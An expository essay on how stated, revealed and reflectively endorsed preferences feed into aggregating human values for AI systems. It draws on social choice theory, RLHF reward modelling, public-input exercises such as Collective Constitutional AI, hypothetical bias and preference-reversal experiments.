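# Stated, revealed and reflectively endorsed preferences as inputs to AI value aggregation

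## The three layers of preference and how preferences are aggregated

An aggregation procedure is a rule that turns many people's preferences into one collective ranking, score or choice. Elections use such rules, and companies that train AI systems on human judgments face the same task, because one model has to serve millions of people who want different things. Researchers in social choice theory, the field of economics and philosophy that studies aggregation, have mostly worked on the rule and assumed the preferences are known. In practice, someone has to find out what each person prefers, and the answer depends on the method. A person may say they prefer one thing, choose another, and endorse a third on reflection. Whoever runs the procedure has to decide which of these to use or how to combine them, and that decision alone can change the outcome.

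### Preferences and their layers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to somebody, compares one item with another, and concerns value rather than fact. Liking coffee is not a preference in this sense, because it doesn't compare coffee with an alternative such as tea.

A set of such comparisons is a ranking, or ordering, only if it meets two conditions, which the economist Kenneth Arrow set out in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950). The person must be able to compare any two options, even if only to be indifferent between them. The comparisons must also be consistent, so that someone who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, also ranks x at least as high as z. People do not always meet these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy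 mentions people who cannot say whether they would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. It also describes a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so each pair ought to count as a tie. Consistency would then make the first and last cups a tie too, yet anyone can tell them apart. Most of the theory nevertheless starts from complete, consistent rankings.

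A stakeholder is a person whose preferences the aggregation procedure is meant to take into account. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for everybody an AI system will affect, a much larger group than the people who give it feedback.

A stakeholder can have three kinds, or layers, of preference over the same outcomes. A stated preference is what a person says they prefer in a survey, an instruction, a vote or an interview. A revealed preference is what an observer infers the person prefers from what they choose or do. A reflectively endorsed preference is one the person stands by, or would stand by, after becoming informed and thinking carefully.

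Not everyone agrees that the layers are separate. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and dropping mental states from the theory. Most economists did not go that far, but some still hold that preferences are just patterns in choice, and on that view it makes little sense to say that a choice got the chooser's preference wrong. Their opponents reply that preferences are states of mind, and that choices are actions that depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Someone picking a degree course picks it for what they expect it to lead to, and that expectation may be false. What people say they prefer can likewise be treated either as more behaviour or as a report from the only person with direct access to the mind in question.

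The endorsed layer is the hardest to define, and writers mean at least two things by it. One sense is hypothetical, as when the philosopher Richard Arneson speaks of the preferences I would have if I deliberated thoroughly and calmly, with all the pertinent information and without errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that nobody has an easy way of finding out what those would be. The other sense is retrospective. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which a person, looking back from a later state of their preferences, still supports the way things went. The two can also differ, since my later self may be neither calm nor well informed.

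Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, describes a smart pantry that records what its owner eats. The owner eats Doritos whenever they are available, so the system infers a preference for them, though the owner may prefer healthier food and be giving in to habit. Suppose the owner also ticked "no snacks at all" on a questionnaire. A month later, after seeing a blood test and thinking about what they enjoy, the owner decides to eat Doritos only at weekends and would defend that choice. The system would stock the pantry differently depending on whether it followed the owner's behaviour (revealed preference), questionnaire answer (stated preference) or considered judgment (reflectively endorsed preference).

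*How Are Preferences Revealed* lists five circumstances in which people's choices are more likely to differ from their actual interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times. At least the last two apply to the snack case. Designers of AI agents that act on someone's behalf already have to choose between stated and revealed preferences. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment comparing agents that learned from a person's past choices with agents that followed the person's written instructions.

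### Rules for combining preferences

Under majority rule, x ranks above y if more people prefer x to y than prefer y to x. This works well enough with two options, but with three the result may not be a ranking at all. Arrow imagined three voters choosing between disarmament, cold war and hot war. One ranks them in that order, another ranks them cold war, hot war, disarmament, and the last ranks them hot war, disarmament, cold war. Majorities then prefer disarmament to cold war, cold war to hot war, and hot war to disarmament. The group's preferences form a cycle even though each voter's are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet had found this paradox in 1785.

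The Borda score, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, is an option's average share of wins in comparisons with the other options, across all voters. With *m* options and *n* voters,

$$\text{Borda}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{number of options that voter } i \text{ ranks below } x}{m-1}.$$

An option's Borda score is 1 if everyone ranks it first, 0 if everyone ranks it last, and a half if everyone ranks it second of three. Ranking options by Borda score never produces a cycle, because the scores are numbers. But the collective ranking of x and y can depend on where people place another option z.

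These rules can disagree about the same voters. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 people and three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B by 12 to 11, B beating C by 13 to 10, and C beating A by 15 to 8. Each option wins under a different reasonable voting rule. Borda scoring, which gives two points for each voter's first choice and one for their second, elects C with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and then counts again, removes C and elects A. Ranked pairs, which breaks the cycle by discarding the narrowest majority, elects B.

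All of this uses only rankings. If people give scores, one can add them up and choose the option with the highest sum, as a utilitarian would. The sum reflects how strongly people feel, which majority rule ignores, but it is meaningful only if a point means the same on everyone's scale. Arrow thought that such addition made no sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains his position, nobody can say how much stronger one person's preference must be to make up for another person's opposite preference. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 supports adding utilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* summarises it, if a planner facing risk maximises expected social welfare and respects individuals' preferences about risky prospects, social welfare has to be a weighted sum of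 individual utilities.

Maximin picks the option whose worst-off person does best. Economists adopted it largely because of John Rawls's theory of justice. Suppose one option gives three people scores of 9, 9 and 1, and another gives all of them 5. The unequal option has the higher sum, 19 to 15, and also wins under majority rule. Maximin picks the equal option, because its lowest score is 5 rather than 1. Maximin also needs scores that are comparable between people, at least well enough to tell who is worst off.

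The unanimity principle, also called the Pareto principle, is a constraint on aggregation procedures rather than a complete procedure. It requires the collective ranking to put x above y if everyone prefers x to y. Hardly anyone objects to it, partly because it doesn't apply to most important decisions, which leave somebody worse off.

Arrow's theorem shows that, with at least three options and a finite group of at least two people, no procedure that uses only individual rankings can meet five modest conditions together. The procedure would have to accept every possible combination of rankings, always return a collective ranking, obey the unanimity principle, rank each pair of options solely by how people rank that pair, and avoid making one person a dictator whose strict preferences always prevail. One way to avoid this result is to drop the condition about pairs, as the Borda score does.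 The theorem applies whatever the rankings record, whether purchases or considered judgments, so it gives no reason to prefer one kind of data to the other.

### What AI developers do

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard way to shape a language model by human judgment. Developers show raters a prompt and two possible answers, and the raters pick the better one. The developers use many such picks to train a reward model, which scores answers and tends to give higher scores to the ones raters chose. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

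Raters disagree, but a reward model gives each answer only one score, so fitting the model has to settle their disagreements. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this makes fitting a reward model an aggregation procedure, whether or not anyone intended it as one, and that under idealised conditions it ranks answers by their Borda scores. The usual statistical interpretation treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one true answer. This is harmless where people mostly agree, but much less so where they hold different values.

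Conitzer and colleagues ask who judges the outputs in this process, by what criteria, and how the developer combines their judgments. They also ask how the judgments people express relate to their actual preferences. That question is about the layers of preference, and a better voting rule does not answer it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes the related point that instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values are different answers to what an AI system should follow.

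### Tastes and values, manifest and true preferences

The founders of social choice theory already knew that a person can hold more than one ranking. Arrow's options were whole states of society, which specify what each person owns, how much each person works, and what the community does together, including "the erection of statues to famous men". A person can rank these states by their own consumption alone, which Arrow called their *tastes*, or can also apply their general standards of equity, which gives what he called their *values*. He held that the ordering by values is the one that matters for finding the best social state, and he noted that markets reflect only tastes.

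Arrow did not think the line between tastes and values was sharp. People enjoy a neighbour's well-kept lawn much as they enjoy their own, though they cannot buy that enjoyment. He also argued that deciding which preferences are none of a person's business is itself a value judgment, which no formal argument can settle in advance. Most people would count a citizen's dislike of factory smoke that ruins their grounds and ignore another's dislike of the existence of heathens in Central Africa, but there is no formal difference between the two.

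Arrow's distinction between tastes and values differs somewhat from the distinction between layers. Tastes and values differ in what they are about, while stated, revealed and endorsed preferences differ in how an analyst learns them and how firmly the person holds them. Values can be revealed, as by a donation to charity, and tastes can be stated, as in a complaint about soup. The two distinctions are still related in practice, because an analyst who has only shopping data will mostly recover tastes, while one who has ballots from the same people may recover something closer to values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow's 1951 book is somewhat ambiguous about which of the two orderings his theorem is best applied to in economic settings. *Consistency between tastes and values* (Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy, 2000) later proposed a test of whether the two fit together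 in one person.

Harsanyi drew a distinction much closer to the three layers in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). A person's *manifest* preferences are those that show in their behaviour, including any based on factual mistakes, careless reasoning or strong passing emotion. Their *true* preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi wanted social utility to be based on people's true preferences.

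Harsanyi's reason was a dilemma that faces anyone who aggregates preferences. He thought it absurd to say that we have as much duty to help people get what they unreasonably want as what they reasonably want. A hedonist can sort wants by whether they lead to pleasure, but Harsanyi rejected any such outside standard because he held that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for them. He concluded that when we say someone wants what is bad for them, we can only mean that the want conflicts with their own deeper preferences, so the correction comes from the person rather than the planner.

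The position is attractive, but I doubt it is as free of outside standards as it sounds, because someone has to judge which state of mind is "most conducive" to rational choice.

Harsanyi also excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the count, even when they pass every test for being a person's true preferences. This filter does not come from the person, and Arrow would have called it a value judgment. Harsanyi conceded that, in practice, people often lack reliable information about one another's manifest preferences, and even more so about their true ones.

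According to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, before behavioural economics took off in the 1980s and 1990s, most economists broadly agreed that people's preferences are complete, consistent, independent of irrelevant context and visible in choice, and that welfare consists in satisfying them. If that were so, an observer could learn what people prefer, and therefore what would make them better off, from their behaviour alone. Experiments then found systematic patterns in people's actual choices that do not fit these assumptions.

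### One assistant, three users

In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Chloe share an AI assistant that they use to talk over their plans, and one setting applies to all three. Agree makes the assistant back whatever the user proposes, Neutral makes it lay out the considerations without taking a side, and Challenge makes it look for flaws. Each person has a score out of 10 for each setting on each layer. The revealed scores come from which conversations they continue or abandon, the stated scores from a questionnaire, and the endorsed scores from a long look back at how their decisions turned out.

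Each cell gives the scores in the order Agree/Neutral/Challenge.

| Layer | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum | Winner by sum | Winner by majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed | 9/5/1 | 8/6/2 | 3/4/6 | 20/15/9 | Agree | Agree |
| Stated | 2/8/6 | 4/9/5 | 1/6/9 | 7/23/20 | Neutral | Neutral |
| Endorsed | 1/5/8 | 7/6/3 | 1/6/9 | 9/17/20 | Challenge | Challenge |

On revealed preferences, Ana and Ben both put Agree first, so it beats each of the other settings by two votes to one, and it has the highest sum. On stated preferences, all three people put Neutral above Agree, and Ana and Ben put Neutral above Challenge, so Neutral wins. On endorsed preferences, Ana and Chloe both put Challenge first, so it beats each of the others by two to one. With the same people and the same rule, each layer produces a different winner. The Borda score gives the same three winners, while Neutral would win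 on all three layers under maximin.

Ana alone changes the majority winner from Agree to Challenge, because Ben and Chloe rank the settings in the same order on the revealed and endorsed layers. Her change is also enough to change the winner by sum. With Ana's endorsed scores and the other two people's revealed scores, the totals are 12, 15 and 16, and Challenge wins. A person's endorsed preference can also match their revealed preference rather than their stated one. Ben asks for Neutral on the questionnaire, but his behaviour favours Agree, and he endorses Agree on reflection.

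Even the unanimity principle restricts the final ranking differently depending on the layer. On the stated layer, everyone prefers both Neutral and Challenge to Agree, so any procedure that obeys the principle must rank Agree last. On the revealed layer, the three people don't all share a preference between any two options, so the same procedure can rank Agree first.

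## How statements and behaviour become preference data

Unlike the scores given for Ana, Ben and Chloe, real scores come from asking people what they want or recording what they do. Both methods lose information before aggregation begins.

### Asking people

A fixed-choice survey is the easiest way to ask many people the same question. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, published a survey of 51,993 Americans that the polling firm YouGov conducted in November and December 2025. Respondents picked their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48% included curing diseases. They also rated how much each of 20 possible harms worried them, and 64% were worried about job losses.

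Percentages like these are easy to compare across states, parties or years. But respondents can't add anything to the list, and the analyst's rules affect the numbers. Anthropic counted everyone who chose "somewhat worried" or higher as worried, so the 64% includes people who are only a little concerned. People could also choose just three hopes but as many fears as they liked, so comparing 64% with 48% doesn't show that Americans fear AI more than they welcome it.

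Interviews let people answer in their own terms. In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to a version of Claude that asked a fixed set of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. The resulting report, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, covers 80,508 people in 159 countries. Claude also classified the transcripts. It assigned each person one main wish, based on what they would have AI do for them if they had a magic wand, and recorded every worry they raised. The most common wishes were professional excellence (18.8%), meaning that AI would handle routine tasks and leave people the more valuable work, personal transformation (13.7%), and help with managing daily life (13.5%). The most common worry was unreliability (26.7%).

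The follow-up questions changed what some people seemed to want. Many began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, they talked about time with their families or time to read. An office worker in Colombia valued efficiency because it had freed an evening to cook with their mother. A survey that listed "be more productive" as an option would have recorded only the first answer.

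Sorting the transcripts loses some of this detail, because a person who wants both more money and more free time is filed under only one heading. The results also depend on the counting rule, since 27% of people named unreliability when the interviewer asked what could go wrong, but 37% discussed it somewhere in the conversation. The sample consists of active Claude users, who had already found AI useful enough to keep using it, and the interviewer asked about hopes before worries.

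Written instructions are closer to what an AI developer needs. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyses 1,500 of them from PRISM, an existing survey of English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. Each person had written a few sentences as if telling an AI model how to behave, and a researcher noted which values each answer mentioned. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers. The next most common value, a category combining helpfulness and friendliness, came up in 23%.

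Even people who asked for truthfulness wanted different things. Some wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, others wanted to hear all sides and make up their own minds, and a few wanted knowledge that is unpopular or politically incorrect. One system can't always satisfy all of them. People disagreed more openly on other points. Of those who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Many also attached conditions, such as wanting the AI never to sound human "unless otherwise asked". A tally of values leaves out these conditions, and its results depend on who codes the responses. Two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

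The answers averaged 40 words, and the median respondent finished the survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes, so the answers mostly record what came to mind first. If someone didn't mention a topic, it is hard to tell whether they care about it. Only 2% of these people asked for privacy. In Anthropic's interviews, which asked people what could go wrong, 13% raised surveillance or privacy. In Anthropic's survey, which asked about government's role in eight listed areas, 56% wanted government to play more than a minimal role in protecting privacy. The questions and samples differ, so the gap between these figures is not due to format alone. Still, it would be rash for an aggregation procedure to use 2% as the share of people who care about privacy.

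### Voting on principles and ranking answers

Another approach is to let people vote on the rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early exercise of this kind, which Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project. The exercise built on Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. A sample of 1,002 US adults used Polis, an online platform on which participants propose statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements that could not work as principles, which left 275.

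To choose among these, the team sorted participants by their voting patterns, which produced two opinion groups. Each statement *s* then received a score for group-aware consensus, the product across groups *g* of the share who agreed with it:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

Statements needed a score of about 0.723 to get in, equivalent to roughly 85% agreement in both groups. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and 95% of the large group and 50% of the small one support a statement. Overall, 80% of people agree with it, but it fails because its score is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475.

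The small group in this example can block a statement that four in five people support, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly fair in describing the process as a kind of majority rule. But a minority too small or too scattered to form its own group cannot block statements this way. The rule reaches consensus by leaving out whatever the groups disagree about. Participants voted on each principle separately, so their votes did not show what the model should do when two popular principles conflict, and the team left that to the model.

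The organisers made other choices that affected the result. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They set the threshold so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They also reworded statements as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

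The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the concepts in the constitutions overlapped, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and did about as well as the other model in language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) observed that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows a specific principle. So people's votes changed the model, but it is unclear how closely its behaviour matched what they had voted for.

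OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) collected preferences about cases instead of principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt by their own preference, and explained their rankings. To compare these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

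The 80% is hard to interpret because the model doing the ranking had already learned from data on human preferences, which OpenAI acknowledges probably influenced how it read the Spec. Turning the rankings into rules required further interpretation. Researchers and AI models looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes to the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. Participants also judged answers without weighing wider effects, so someone could favour more permissive rules on erotica without considering children's safety. OpenAI says capturing such trade-offs would take more context and time for deliberation, which deliberative methods try to provide. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in public input of this kind.

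### Recording what people do

Companies that run AI systems can also infer preferences from users' behaviour. A click suggests that the user preferred that item to the others on the screen, though they may have clicked it just because it was at the top. A return visit suggests that the user preferred the system to whatever else they could have done with the time, but the company has no record of what that was. A user who regenerates an answer was probably unhappy with the original, or was curious to see another. A programmer who accepts a suggested edit preferred it to writing their own, perhaps after checking it carefully, or perhaps because they wanted to finish work.

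These records have an advantage over survey answers because the users were pursuing their own goals and were affected by the results. However, the records do not include users' reasons, and they usually end with the session. Anthropic built the interviewer because its privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations with Claude could not show what people later did with Claude's answers or how they felt about them.

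To get from such records to preferences, analysts rely on the principle of revealed preference. As Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, define it, the analyst uses observed choices to uncover the preferences in a person's mind. This requires the choices to be consistent. If a person chooses x from a menu, they must also choose x from any smaller menu that still contains it. In symbols, where *c(B)* is what the person chooses from menu *B*,

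$$\text{if } c(B) \in A \subseteq B, \text{ then } c(A) = c(B).$$

Someone who picks the short summary when offered a short, a medium and a long one should still pick the short one when the long one is no longer available. A more general version of this condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, allows for ties. If two menus both contain x and y, and a person is willing to choose x from the first and y from the second, they must also be willing to choose x from the second. A person's choices from all possible menus fit some ranking if and only if those choices satisfy this axiom.

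People can break the condition even when they choose in an orderly way. Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveller who first rules out any hotel that has fewer stars and a higher price than another on the list, then compares the rest by a more complicated rule. Suppose hotel B beats hotel C on stars and price, and that in direct comparisons the traveller chooses A over B, and C over A. Offered all three, the traveller rules out C because of B and then chooses A. Offered only A and C, the traveller chooses C. An analyst who knows about the two steps can still learn a lot from these choices, but one who assumes a single ranking will find them contradictory.

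The order of options causes a similar problem. Someone who takes the first acceptable item on a list may choose differently if the list is rearranged, so Rubinstein and Salant argue that analysts should take the order into account where they can observe it. This seems especially important for clicks, since the company showing the options usually decides their order.

Behaviour also cannot reveal preferences between outcomes that no single person controls. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, two people do well if they choose the same action, and both would rather coordinate on *a* than on *b*. If both are doing *b*, neither gains by switching alone. Their choices can show that each wants to match the other, but not that both would prefer *a*, so an observer who sees only their behaviour can't tell that the unanimity principle favours *a*. A default setting for millions of users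 is the same kind of outcome, because each user can change their own setting but none chooses what everyone else gets.

### Turning choices into scores

Real people don't choose the same thing every time, and people who rate AI answers sometimes contradict themselves. The usual response is to treat choice as noisy. In the noisy-choice model, the probability of choosing x from a set of options *S* is

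$$P(x \mid S) = \frac{e^{\beta u(x)}}{\sum_{y \in S} e^{\beta u(y)}},$$

where *u(x)* is the utility of x to the person and *β* measures how reliably they choose what is better for them. Each option's weight rises exponentially with its utility, and its probability is its share of the total weight. When *β* is 0 the person chooses at random, and when it is very large they almost always choose the best option.

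With two options and *β* set to 1, this becomes the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{e^{u(x)}}{e^{u(x)} + e^{u(y)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(x) - u(y))}}.$$

If answer x has a utility of 2 and answer y a utility of 1, the person picks x with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or about 73%. Analysts use the formula in reverse. If they see x win 73 comparisons out of 100, they infer a utility gap of ln(73/27), or about 1. They can infer only the gap, because adding 10 to both utilities would not change the probability. They would also infer the same gap whether one person picks x 73% of the time or, in a group of 100, 73 people always pick x and 27 always pick y.

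In AI development, most such comparisons come from paid raters, and they do not fit cleanly into either the stated or the revealed layer. Huang and colleagues, for example, recruited raters in the United States, paid them at least $15.50 an hour, and had them talk to two models at once and choose the response they preferred at each turn. The raters compared the models on helpfulness and harmlessness. Such ratings are choices, as revealed preferences are, but they are also like survey replies in two ways. Raters do not normally take the medical advice or run the code they are judging, so a bad choice has no consequences for them, and they may be applying the developer's idea of a good answer rather than their own. A user who compares two answers to their own question is closer to revealing a preference, because they need one of the answers.

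Comparisons leave out a lot even when raters take great care. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that a comparison does not record why a rater preferred an answer, how strongly they preferred it, or whether they were thinking of themselves or of the public good. Raters also cannot ask for something that neither answer offers.

### When answers cost nothing

Economists have long compared what people say they would pay for something with what they pay when the purchase is real, mostly to find out whether surveys can value things like clean air that have no market price. People tend to name a higher figure in the survey, which is called hypothetical bias. List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, combined 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about 3 on average.

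*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) argued that the problem was smaller than this suggests. It included only studies that reported what people would pay in money and used the same method for the hypothetical and the real question, which left 28 studies with 83 comparisons. The mean ratio of hypothetical to real payment was 2.60, but the median was 1.35. A few extreme results, one of them above 25, had pulled up the mean. List and Gallet had reported less bias when people say what they would pay than when they say what they would accept as compensation, but Murphy and colleagues showed that this finding depended on two extreme values from a single study.

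Later work falls between the two. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* used 462 observations from 87 studies and estimated the overstatement at a factor of two. Most studies find at least some overstatement, but there are exceptions, such as an experiment in which people's hypothetical and real offers for strawberries matched.

If everyone exaggerated by the same factor, it would do little harm to aggregation, because every total would grow in proportion. But Murphy and colleagues found that the bias increases with the amount, which can change the option that wins. Their model predicts almost no overstatement at $10, a factor of 1.5 at $21.50 and a factor of 2 at $32.50. Suppose three people say they would pay $10 each for option x, and a fourth says they would pay $32.50 for option y. Option y wins by $32.50 to $30 on these stated figures. If the model's ratios applied to these four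 people, they would actually pay about $30 for x and $16 for y, so x would win. The ratios are averages across studies, so they can't be used to correct a particular person's answer.

Survey design can reduce the bias. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018), a review of 131 studies, found that it helps to have people choose between options, warn them that respondents tend to exaggerate, convince them that their answers may have real consequences, and ask them afterwards how sure they are. Murphy and colleagues also found less bias when people made choices than when they named a price, perhaps because a choice makes the alternatives explicit.

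These studies are about money, so their ratios don't apply to opinions about AI, but the incentive is similar. A person who writes that an AI must always cite its sources doesn't have to read the longer answers that result. Rankings of complete answers, like those OpenAI collected, may therefore be a better guide than lists of demands, because raters can see what following a demand would look like.

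### When behaviour fits opposite goals

Behaviour has a different weakness, which is that even consistent choices can misrepresent what a person prefers. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person who knows exactly what would make them happy but, through some fault in their thinking, always chooses the option that would make them least happy. An analyst could easily infer a ranking from such consistent choices, but it would be the reverse of the person's actual preferences.

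Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function, which scores each action by how well it serves the person's goals, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and error. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both. But Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour.

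Take Ana, whose chat history favours Agree over Challenge. The noisy-choice formula can describe this with opposite goals:

| Account of Ana | Utility of Agree | Utility of Challenge | *β* | Chance of choosing Agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers agreement and usually chooses what she prefers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| She prefers a challenge and usually chooses what she doesn't prefer | −1 | 0 | −1 | 73% |

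The two minus signs cancel, because (−*β*)(−*u*) = *βu*. They cancel for every possible set of options, so watching Ana for longer would not help. The problem remains even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Ana's behaviour would also fit an account in which she wants nothing and follows a fixed rule that happens to produce it.

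Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Two minus signs add very little to a program, so the reversed account is about as simple as the original, and accounts like the fixed rule are among the simplest. A realistic account is probably much longer, because it has to specify the strength of every bias, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They prove the results about the reversed and fixed-rule accounts, given a reasonable programming language, while their claim about realistic accounts is a conjecture supported by arguments.

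The reversed account of Ana is implausible, but sometimes both accounts are plausible. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that loses only if he has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet rather than folding. If she wants money, she may have reasoned from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. If she is attracted to him and wants to flatter him by letting him win, she may have concluded from his confidence that he has them. The two goals are opposites, but calling is sensible in both cases, given what she believes.

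An observer could probably settle the matter by watching Alice when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but reply that anyone who judges people this way already relies on assumptions about human thinking that cannot be learned from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few modest ones will be enough.

The noisy-choice model already contains such an assumption, since it normally requires *β* to be positive, so people are more likely to choose what is better for them. That rules out the reversed account of Ana. But the model also treats mistakes as random, so it goes wrong when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If the owner of the smart pantry eats Doritos on nine evenings out of ten, the model gives a utility gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, in favour of Doritos, however much the owner regrets it. More evenings of data would make the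 estimate more precise without correcting the error. The error can also reinforce itself, as when a system shows people manipulative advertisements and then treats their purchases as evidence that they really like the product.

Other researchers have built particular biases into the model, such as a tendency to give too little weight to the future, and estimated people's preferences and biases together. This works only for biases that the modeller has thought of. A more flexible approach starts from a model of noisy choice and learns systematic departures from it, assuming that people are not too far from rational. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest using people's judgments about when someone is being irrational, since people often agree on this, though they note that such judgments vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. They also consider examining the decision-maker's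 internal workings. If Alice were a program, one could check whether it estimated its chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but only if one knew what its variables stood for.

Asking people what they want is another way to choose between the accounts, but it also requires an assumption, because answering a question is itself behaviour. Ana's questionnaire answers are evidence that her chat history misrepresents her only if she mostly means what she says and has a fair idea of what she wants.

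## Preference reversals and framing effects

Even if Ana means what she says and has a fair idea of what she wants, her answers can depend on which question she gets. Psychologists have found pairs of questions that ought to produce the same ranking but regularly produce opposite ones. An analyst who asks only one question from such a pair will not notice the problem, and may get a different collective result from an analyst who asks the other.

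### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed people pairs of bets such as this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely win | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

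In the first of three experiments, 173 male students chose which bet they would rather play from pairs containing a likely win and a long shot. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Anyone who would rather have the likely win should ask more for it. The students chose the likely win about half the time, but 127 of them (73%) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the likely win. This is a preference reversal, in which the ranking of two options changes when only the method of asking changes.

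The students were not torn between the bets, since they reported feeling just as strongly about the choices they went on to reverse as about the others. Lichtenstein and Slovic also checked whether carelessness could explain the pattern. Let *p* be the chance that a student truly prefers the likely win, *r* the chance of picking the wrong bet by mistake, and *s* the chance of pricing the two bets in the wrong order by mistake. Then

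$$P(\text{choose likely win, price long shot higher}) = p(1-r)s + (1-p)r(1-s),$$

$$P(\text{choose long shot, price likely win higher}) = pr(1-s) + (1-p)(1-r)s.$$

No values fit the results, because the three experiments would require *p*(1 − *p*) to be between 0.27 and 0.315, and it cannot exceed 0.25. At the nearest possible value, *p* = 0.5, the two kinds of reversal would be equally likely, but in the first experiment 42.5% of the answers were reversals of the first kind and only 3.1% were of the second.

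Reversals were less common when people named a buying price for a bet instead of a selling price, because they priced long shots lower. Reversals persisted when real money was at stake. In the third experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. They made every choice and set every price three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last round. Six still reversed whenever they had chosen the bet more likely to win, and another five did so some of the time.

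Lichtenstein and Slovic then tried to talk the students out of the reversal, if necessary by describing a money pump. Suppose a student prefers the likely win but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $6. The experimenter sells the student the long shot for $6, swaps it for the likely win, and buys that back for $4. The student is $2 poorer, owns neither bet, and by their own answers should be willing to repeat the trades. Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed some answers after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about the money pump. Two refused, insisting that both answers reflected how they felt.

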